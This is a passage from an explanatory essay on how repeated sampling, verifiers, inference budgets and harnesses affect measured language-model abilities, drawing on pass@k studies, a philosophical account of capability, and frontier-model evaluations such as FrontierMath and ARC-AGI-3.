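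The experiment also shows the risk of predicting results at large budgets from results at small ones. Yang fitted a statistical model to the first 256 attempts and used it to predict the result at 4,096. The prediction put one GRPO version ahead and the imitation-trained version behind. The reverse happened, though the prediction's margins of error were wide enough to include both outcomes. At a success rate of either one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, 256 attempts will usually produce no successes. With 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98% at the first rate and 4% at the second.

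These findings come from a single-author preprint, although Yang has released the code and the counts for each problem. The controlled runs used a small model and 17 to 30 times fewer training steps than DeepScaleR or ProRL, so they can't show what prolonged training would do. The clean test covers only models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and nearly all the evidence concerns mathematics.

Some correct answers may also be lucky. In the first evaluation of the controlled runs, the base model gave about 18 different answers per problem, while the GRPO versions gave about 4. More varied answers give the base model more chances to reach the right one without sound reasoning. Variety can't fully explain the results, though, because the imitation-trained version gave only about 9 different answers and still beat the base model. Yang checked the base model's reasoning on some of the problems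 that ProRL lost, but the comparison up to 4,096 attempts counts only final answers.

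## When a rare success counts as an ability

Suppose a base model proves a theorem once in 4,096 attempts. More sampling would give a better estimate of its success rate, but it wouldn't settle whether a model with that success rate can prove the theorem. That depends on what "can" means, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

### Any chance at all, or success every time

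In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM would write a particular 100-token proof about once in $10^{500}$ attempts. If any nonzero chance of success were enough for ability, UNIFORM could prove every theorem that has a short enough proof. Harding and Sharadin think UNIFORM has very few abilities.

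The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolled a six with a fair die was able to do so in the simple sense, because they did it. Intentional ability also requires some control over the result. Philosophers disagree about how much control, and it may be a matter of degree.

Requiring reliable success on the first attempt is too strict. The encyclopedia lists hitting a Major League fastball among the rarer human abilities, and even very good batters fail to get a hit about seven times out of ten. A first-attempt score also depends on the settings. Karan and Du raised their base models' scores considerably just by lowering the temperature. Harding and Sharadin similarly point out that a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may fail to do so in a badly lit room without losing the ability.

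### Success when the model tries

On one definition, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, such as a suitable prompt and temperature. Harding and Sharadin think that most machine-learning researchers use roughly this definition, but it counts some coincidences as abilities. In their example, a prompt tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer every time without adding the numbers.

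They therefore add a requirement that the model try. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model is "trying", in their technical sense, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This doesn't require intentions. An evaluator can test for it by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 but stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. With the rigged prompt, the answer stays at 57 whatever the numbers are, so it doesn't count as an attempt at addition.

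To evaluate a model in this way, a researcher gives it many questions under several conditions, discards the outputs that don't count as attempts, and calculates the success rate on the rest. This works well for models trained to refuse harmful requests. A refusal isn't an attempt, so such a model can keep its ability to write hate speech even if it hardly ever writes any.

Most of the base model's failures in Zhang and colleagues' AIME tests seem to be real attempts that went wrong. Excluding its unfinished answers would raise its success rate only from 10% to about 11%, still far below the GRPO model's. Talk of latent ability can therefore mislead on hard mathematics if it suggests that a base model, like a model that refuses, has the skill and merely doesn't use it.

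### Testing the account on one success in 10,000

Suppose a model writes a correct proof of a theorem once in 10,000 samples. Most of its failed proofs would have been different if the theorem had been different, so they count as attempts. The model succeeds on about 0.01% of its attempts, which isn't reliable by any ordinary standard. On the most natural reading of the account, the model can't prove the theorem.

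However, the result depends on how we describe the task. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, discuss an AIME problem about the zeros of $\sin(7\pi\sin(5x))$ between 0 and $2\pi$. At a temperature of 0.7, Qwen3-4B solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts. Both solutions reduced the problem to $\sin(5x) = k/7$ for whole numbers $k$ from −7 to 7 and counted the solutions for each $k$. The model succeeds 0.2% of the time if the task is to count the zeros, but if the task is to count them by this method, it may have tried only twice and succeeded both times. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about ability claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but they don't say how narrow the range has to be.

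Their account also requires success across many similar questions, not just repeated success on one. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, and treats a single failure as possibly accidental. A single success may also be accidental, but a model that solves each of 200 similar problems about once in 10,000 attempts at least shows a consistent pattern.

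A more serious problem is that the sampling procedure is one of the conditions an evaluator may vary. Harding and Sharadin hold that changing it can bring out an ability without altering the ability. Suppose the procedure draws 50,000 attempts, runs each through a proof checker and returns the first one that passes. This procedure would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the model would count as able to prove the theorem after all. UNIFORM would count too, given enough attempts. The test for trying would hardly exclude it, because a different theorem would lead the checker to accept a different proof.

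They would treat a model and the software around it as a new model when that software is especially complex, so the ability would belong to the combination. But drawing samples until one passes a check takes only a very simple program, so this may not apply to it. They also describe the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention, and suggest including whatever stays the same across all evaluations. By that rule, a checker would be part of the model if every evaluator used one.

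Another difficulty, long known to philosophers, is that someone might succeed if they tried but be unable to try. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible amendment, which is to consider whether an action leading to success is practically available. For a language model, they suggest measuring this by the probability that the model produces the relevant kind of text. By this measure, a proof that appears once in 10,000 attempts is available, but only to a very small degree.

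Treating ability as a matter of degree seems to suit these cases better than a yes-or-no judgment. Wang and colleagues similarly use two thresholds, calling a problem practically impossible for a model if the model's success rate is below the lower one and a capability if the rate is above the upper one. The model is still learning to solve problems in between. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and the right choice may depend on the task. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, success in even one situation may be concerning.

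### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

Researchers have measured how far rare successes can take a model. The best-known study is by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, who sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They reported coverage, their name for pass@k averaged over a benchmark. The models are old now, but the gains were striking:

| Model and benchmark | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
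|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite (real software faults) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |

On SWE-bench Lite, the best system at the time solved 43% of problems with one attempt per problem. Repeated sampling from a cheaper model could save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

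Much of Pythia-160M's 57% is probably guesswork, because the model is tiny, many answers in MATH are small whole numbers, and Brown and colleagues checked only the final answer. For a better model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they did read 105 solutions that matched the listed answers to grade-school problems, and the reasoning was sound in 96.

Three of the other nine came from a problem whose listed answer was wrong. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got credit for matching that answer. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave it in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only problem in the set it appeared unable to solve.

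### Having the right answer and picking it out

A user needs a single answer, so a correct one among 10,000 attempts has to be picked out. Brown and colleagues tested three ways of choosing an answer on MATH: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The largest gain in accuracy from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. At 10,000 attempts, that method chose a wrong answer on more than half of the problems even though a correct one was among the samples.

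A rare correct answer can't win a vote, and the model's confidence may not identify it either. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe measured how uncertain Qwen3-4B was about each next token. On an easy problem, the model tended to be less uncertain in its correct attempts than in its wrong ones. On a hard problem, where only 2 of 1,024 attempts were correct, it wasn't consistently less uncertain in the correct ones.

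That example is only one problem, but it bears on the distinction between simple and intentional ability. If nothing in a model's behaviour separates its rare correct answer from its many wrong ones, the model has little control over whether it succeeds. It may have reasoned soundly on the successful attempt, so the success isn't pure chance, but it could not have identified that attempt as the correct one.

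### Why coverage grows so steadily

In many of Brown and colleagues' experiments, coverage rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in attempts. This is slower than for a single problem, where the chance of failing all $k$ attempts, $(1-p)^k$, falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the difference to the mix of problems in a benchmark, where a few very hard problems keep coverage down long after the model has solved the rest.

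An invented benchmark shows the effect. Suppose a quarter of its problems have a success rate of one in 10, a quarter one in 100, a quarter one in 1,000 and a quarter one in 10,000. The second row below adds a fifth group of the same size that the model can never solve:

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% | 100% |
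| With an impossible fifth group | 2% | 15% | 35% | 55% | 73% | 80% |

Both rows rise steadily up to 10,000 attempts. A researcher who stopped there would see no clear sign that one benchmark has a ceiling of 80%, so steady growth in coverage is poor evidence that the growth will continue.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to predict coverage at large $k$ from a smaller number of attempts. It assumes that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After fitting these to the observed successes and failures, it predicts

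$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right].$$

The method also varies the number of attempts from problem to problem, which makes better use of a fixed budget. It may predict coverage at 10,000 attempts well, but its beta distribution gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero. The method therefore assumes that no problem is impossible, and its predicted coverage always approaches 100% as $k$ grows.

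### Problems that more sampling did not solve

Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on CodeContests, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts at each, perhaps because the models had seen little code in training. But a model that fails a problem 10,000 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.03% on it.

In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the research group Epoch AI looked for a limit on how much of FrontierMath models could solve with repeated attempts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers are difficult to guess. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last added only 1.5, which suggested that the total would stay below 50% however many runs GPT-5 had. Epoch AI then gave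 GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish an impossible problem from a very unlikely success. If a problem takes ten steps and GPT-5 gets each one right half the time, it would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it, and Epoch AI would still call that problem "within reach". Some of the unsolved problems may also have been faulty, and if a problem's listed answer was wrong, a correct solution would have counted as a failure. The estimate allowed for errors in 10% of the problems. However, the part of the benchmark that the experiment used had 290 problems in 2025, and the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in that part.

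Changing how a model samples can also let it solve more problems. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe increased Qwen3-4B's attempts on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 from 1,024 to 13,312, all at a temperature of 0.7. This produced some extra correct answers, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning behind them and rejected them all as guesses. When the researchers instead spread the attempts over temperatures from 0 to 1.2, coverage rose by 6.7 percentage points, because the model solved some hard problems only at particular temperatures.

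That gain amounts to two more problems solved. The paper's larger headline figure, an average gain of 7.3 points over four models and five benchmarks, comes from comparing 1,024 attempts at one temperature with about 12 times as many across all temperatures, so the extra attempts could account for part of it. Chance also matters, because a model that solves a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts on average will fail all of another 1,024 about 13% of the time, even at the same temperature.

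Still, the result is a reason not to call a problem impossible for a model after testing only one setting. When sampled at several temperatures, Qwen3-4B also solved as many AIME 2025 problems as Polaris-4B, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, although it needed many more attempts. Qwen3-4B had already been trained to reason, so this isn't a comparison with a purely pretrained model.

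### What one success in a million costs

Suppose that a model does have a small but real chance of solving a problem. If the chance is $p$ per attempt, the number of attempts needed for even odds of at least one success is

$$k = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{0.693}{p}.$$

At one success per million attempts, this comes to about 693,000 attempts. Assume that each attempt uses 10,000 tokens and that a million tokens cost $10, so one attempt costs 10 cents:

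| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for even odds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | $6.90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | $693 |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | $69,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 693 million | $69 million |

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the cost of a 95% chance of at least one success rises to about $300,000. That would be cheap for the proof of a famous conjecture but far too expensive for a homework problem. If ability means success within a budget someone would pay, a model could be able to solve one problem and unable to solve another with the same success rate, just because the first answer is worth more.

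These prices matter for the debate about RLVR. On the 20-step problem discussed earlier, training that raises the success rate per step from 50% to 90% cuts the cost of an even chance of solving it from about $70,000 to 60 cents, a factor of more than 100,000. Hardly anyone would have paid the original price, even if the training could be described as making an existing solution easier to find.

The table leaves out the time needed to check the proofs. Checking 693,000 proofs would take eight days for a program that checks one per second, and about 58 working years for a mathematician who spends ten minutes on each.

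### What the verifier contributes

A person who doesn't know the code for a three-digit lock can open it by trying all 1,000 combinations, but we wouldn't say they knew the code. They found it because the lock opens only for the right combination. Similarly, when a model samples until an answer passes a verifier, the verifier supplies the missing information about which answer is right.

Information theory offers a rough way to divide the credit between the model and the checker. Picking out an event with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information. Suppose that a theorem has only one acceptable proof, which is 100 tokens long. UNIFORM contributes nothing towards finding it, so the checker has to supply all of the roughly 1,660 bits. If a model writes the proof once in a million attempts, the checker supplies only about 20 bits and the model's probabilities account for the rest,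 so by this measure the model deserves almost all of the credit. But the user still needs the checker's 20 bits to find the correct proof among a million attempts.

The source of the verifier's information also matters. On MATH, coverage relies on a list of correct answers, and anyone who has the list doesn't need the model. A proof checker for Lean only applies the rules of logic, so it can confirm a proof that nobody has seen before. When it does, the model and the checker have together produced a proof that neither could have produced alone in any reasonable time, so it seems most accurate to credit the pair with the ability.

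Code with tests is similar, but the tests are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same program. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems they checked rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

Tests that accept wrong programs are worse for repeated sampling, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out. Suppose one program in a million is correct, and the tests pass one in 10,000 of the wrong ones. For every correct program that passes, about 100 wrong ones do, so the first program to pass has about a 1% chance of being correct. Drawing more samples doesn't improve that proportion. The verifier therefore has to be more accurate when correct solutions are rarer.

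Many tasks have no quick check. No test suite can assess a legal strategy or a business plan, and a good judge may need hours to assess one. Repeated sampling can then help only if a person or another model can recognise a good answer. If the model that produced the answers could reliably pick out the good ones itself, the attempts and the selection would come from the same weights, and the success would not depend on an outside verifier.

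## What larger budgets do for frontier models

Researchers can compare a base model with its trained version only if they have access to both, so nearly all the evidence on RLVR comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. People disagree about whether this evidence applies to the strongest commercial systems, which have probably had far more reinforcement learning. Outsiders usually can't test the base models behind those systems, but they can give the finished systems more inference-time compute and see what changes.

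### Extra inference in place of a larger model

Before reasoning models went on sale, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether extra inference could replace a bigger model. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, they gave competition mathematics problems to a small version of Google's PaLM 2. In one method, a second model scored each step of a solution and a search continued from the promising ones. In the other, the model revised its own answer several times. Prompting alone didn't produce useful revisions, so the researchers first fine-tuned the model to revise, and part of any gain from revision came from that training.

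Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 samples. Revision suited easier problems, where the first attempt was usually close. Harder problems were more likely to need independent attempts or a search. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of ordinary best-of-many sampling with about a quarter of the computation, though this figure excludes the computation needed to estimate difficulty.

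They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered only once, keeping total computation equal. A larger model costs more to pretrain and more to run. Suppose it has $M$ times as many weights, and both models process $X$ tokens in pretraining and $Y$ tokens in use. On the usual estimates of six operations per weight for each training token and two for each token in use, the small model can spend

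$$M + 3(M-1)\frac{X}{Y}$$

times as many tokens on each answer for the same total. With $M = 14$, that is 404 times as many if $Y$ is a tenth of $X$, but only about 18 times as many if $Y$ is ten times $X$. A rarely used model therefore has far more computation to spare for each answer than a popular one.

When usage was light, the small model with extra inference often did better than the larger model. With heavier usage, it still did better on easy problems, but the larger model did better on hard ones. Extra inference helped very little on the hardest problems, where the small model made hardly any attempts that were even partly right. This makes sense if these methods mostly select or repair such attempts.

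*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported more dramatic results than earlier work. A model with 1 billion weights beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, and a 7B model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024. But a separate model scored each small model's steps, so these comparisons were between two models and one. The best method also varied with the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that no method worked best for all eight open models they tested, which had up to 235 billion weights.

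### The AI Security Institute's experiment

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test on frontier systems. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. Their main experiment used three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran all six on the same five benchmarks with the same scaffold and budgets. They also reused the institute's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models.

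| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (hard subset) | Medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 5 million |
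| Cyber CTFs | Short security exercises | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | One long security exercise in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

These limits count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent that rereads a history of 100,000 tokens at each of 100 steps uses 10 million tokens on reading alone. When the history grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, so a run could continue past the length of text the model could read at once.

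A model could also submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each submission, the scaffold prompted it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. The run ended if three or more submissions in a row had the same meaning. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned). In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task in each condition, except that the cybersecurity tests used only the condition with feedback.

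With or without feedback, a run counted as solved if any submission was correct, so the scoring relied on an answer key to find the best submission. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

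McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their own budget limits with scores at the limits other evaluators commonly use, to see what typical evaluations miss. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
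| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the token budget grew by only about 40%, and all six models' scores were still rising at the limit. At least with this scaffold, extra tokens barely raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro, where the budget nearly doubled, or on HealthBench, where it grew more than 600-fold.

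The two large gains are less certain than they look. The FrontierMath set has only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems, and the gains varied greatly between models. The problems are also public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. For Humanity's Last Exam, the usual limit of 64,000 tokens counts only those a model writes, while the study's limit also counts those it reads. This makes the usual budget look smaller than it is and may exaggerate the gain somewhat.

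On the shorter cybersecurity exercises, the scores of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. On the long exercise, three of five models were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 after few steps and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview close to completion.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, because it solves the same tasks more consistently, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes within the limit more often. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on tasks within the model's reach. Efficiency is the number of tokens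 the model writes to solve a task within its reach.

They fitted a statistical model to estimate how each measure changed from the oldest to the newest system on a task of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Tokens written per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | No clear change |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | No clear change |
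| HealthBench | +9.7 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

On the shorter cybersecurity exercises, reach rose by 48.8 points and reliability by 21.8. Reach rose on every benchmark in this analysis. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity exercises, it rose most on the harder tasks.

A larger budget can't explain these improvements, because the older models had the same budget. At the maximum budget, the newer model scored higher in 14 of the 15 possible pairs of models on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and in 13 of 15 on Humanity's Last Exam. The two oldest models also levelled off earlier on FrontierMath, while the later ones generally kept improving. The newer models' weights evidently let them make better use of a long run. This agrees with the earlier experiments on carrying out long plans, in which models with the same task and plenty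 of room differed greatly in how far they got.

Reach and reliability are hard to separate. A model that solves a task in 10% of runs has only about an 8% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs. At a success rate of 50%, the chance is 81%. A task can therefore enter a new model's reach because the model solves it more consistently, even if its predecessor already solved it occasionally. The same ambiguity affects the dispute over RLVR, where a large rise in a tiny success rate can look like a new ability.

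The study also can't show what caused the better results, because it compares finished models. GPT-5.4 may differ from GPT-5 in size, pretraining data and fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. To find out whether reinforcement learning added solutions, the companies would have to test each system against its own base model. They would also need far more than the study's ten runs per task, since crossovers in small models often appeared only after tens or hundreds of attempts. The results are therefore compatible with both the sharpening view and its opposite.

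### What feedback adds

Letting a model submit more than one answer helped on every benchmark in the main experiment. Knowing whether each answer was right helped further, by very different amounts. The table gives the gain from the first submission to the best result, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
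| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

The effect of feedback was statistically clear only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Both conditions give credit for any correct submission, so feedback must have changed what the models did next, not just identified which answer to keep. Without feedback, a model that treats its wrong answer as correct tends to resubmit it until the run ends, whereas feedback prompts it to look for a different one. On Humanity's Last Exam, models kept finding correct answers this way for about a dozen submissions.

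On SWE-Bench Pro, doubling the token limit added 0.3 points, while allowing more than one submission added about 14 points on average. Nearly all of that gain came within three or four submissions, so it didn't require the larger token limit. Published evaluations of this benchmark usually allow one submission, if they report a number at all, and therefore miss most of the gain regardless of their token limit.

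Most runs also ended well before the token limit. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench stopped because the model kept repeating an answer. On TerminalBench, about 66% stopped for this reason and the rest ran out of tokens. A flat curve between 1 and 10 million tokens may therefore mean that the model had stopped trying anything new, or that the rule that stops a run for repetition took effect too early. It doesn't show that a model that kept working for 10 million tokens would have done no better.

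Older results suggest that reasoning models benefit more from feedback than conventional ones. In *Eureka Inference-Time Scaling Insights*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o repeated attempts to find the shortest route between 13 points, with feedback after each failure. The reasoning model, o1, improved much faster than GPT-4o, and faster with feedback than with independent attempts. This again compares two products, but it fits the idea that training can teach a model to use information it receives while working. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, the newest models tended to gain less from resubmitting on TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam, apparently because they solved more on the first try.

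### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their recorded runs to ask how best to divide a fixed number of tokens. They compared one run that could use the whole budget with ten independent runs that each got a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. The results at the largest budget, averaged over the six models, were as follows:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs do better |
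|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | From about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | From about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | From 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | From 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | From 9–10 million |

On the last three benchmarks, the model works with tools over many steps, and a run that ends too soon achieves little. Ten runs did better on these benchmarks only when the total budget was large enough for each run to make progress. Similarly, in the graph-search experiments, voting was nearly useless until each chain was long enough to complete the search.

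HealthBench's 28-point gain deserves less weight than its size suggests. Its scores are continuous, so McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if it scored above the overall median. A single run therefore passes about half the time by construction, and a set of ten passes if any one run does. Like any pass@k figure, the result also depends on having a perfect verifier.

Newer models benefited less from restarts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten shorter runs than with one long run, even at the largest budget. This is probably because some problems needed more than the million tokens each shorter run received. A model that already succeeds nearly every time has little to gain from restarts, but that wouldn't make its score fall.

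Frontier systems seem to differ most from the small models in the crossover studies in how they can use a larger budget. Researchers measured the small models' latent ability by drawing hundreds of independent attempts. On a long task, a frontier system can achieve more when the same computation is used in a single run, because it can build on its earlier work. A pass@k curve made from short attempts could therefore miss much of what such a system can do.

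### Open problems for $300 each

A model may have already seen the solutions to benchmark problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that avoids this by using unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing the problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a program can check the result and a correct guess without a proof earns no credit.

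Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and various agent setups, and its total rose to five:

| Problem | Within the $300 test | Successes in all attempts | Cost of each solution |
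|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Not solved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Not solved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Not solved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of the 68 problems, 74 and 126, every time it tried, usually for well under $300. The other four models each failed both within a $300 budget. Because Astra succeeded consistently, even a lead of two problems to zero is good evidence that it could do something the others couldn't do reliably at the same price.

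Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have stopped those runs before they finished. The larger budget per attempt probably helped, but Epoch AI also varied the agent setup and didn't test the budget separately. Finding all five solutions took over $220,000 of computation, most of it spent on failed attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

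Astra solved none of the other 63 problems in 172 attempts, including those in the original test. Three failures in a row on a single problem are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, but 172 failures across all 63 problems suggest an average success rate below about 2% per attempt.

Some of the difficulty may be in writing the proof for Lean. The ordinary proof of an earlier AI result on the Erdős unit distance conjecture took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep known result that Lean's library lacked. A model might find the right argument but run out of money before formalising it.

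A model that solves an open problem can't have copied a complete published solution, but its reasoning may or may not be new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. A supporter of the sharpening view could argue that Astra's base model already contained all the necessary steps. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this, and at hundreds of dollars per attempt, thousands of samples would be expensive even for OpenAI.

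Several more of the problems have since been solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by people or AI systems as of October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. So at least 12 of the problems that Astra failed to solve can be solved. But the count of 17 includes solutions from any source at any cost, so it can't be compared with Astra's two out of 68.

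### The same model with and without its earlier reasoning

On another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score depended heavily on the scaffold, which the ARC Prize Foundation calls a harness. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model must explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and finish it in as few actions as possible. The score compares the model's number of actions with a human baseline, so it isn't simply the share of games completed.

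ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. At each setting for reasoning effort, Astra's score and the total cost of the test were:

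| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the combinations of game and effort setting that it solved with both harnesses.

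Whether more reasoning helps also depends on the harness. Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the adapter, where the score was already close to the ceiling. An evaluator who used only one harness could conclude either that Astra depends heavily on its reasoning budget or that it hardly needs one.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history, which also cut the tokens it wrote to about a sixth. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history became too long, so the model had to work out the game again at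 each turn. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support its explanation.

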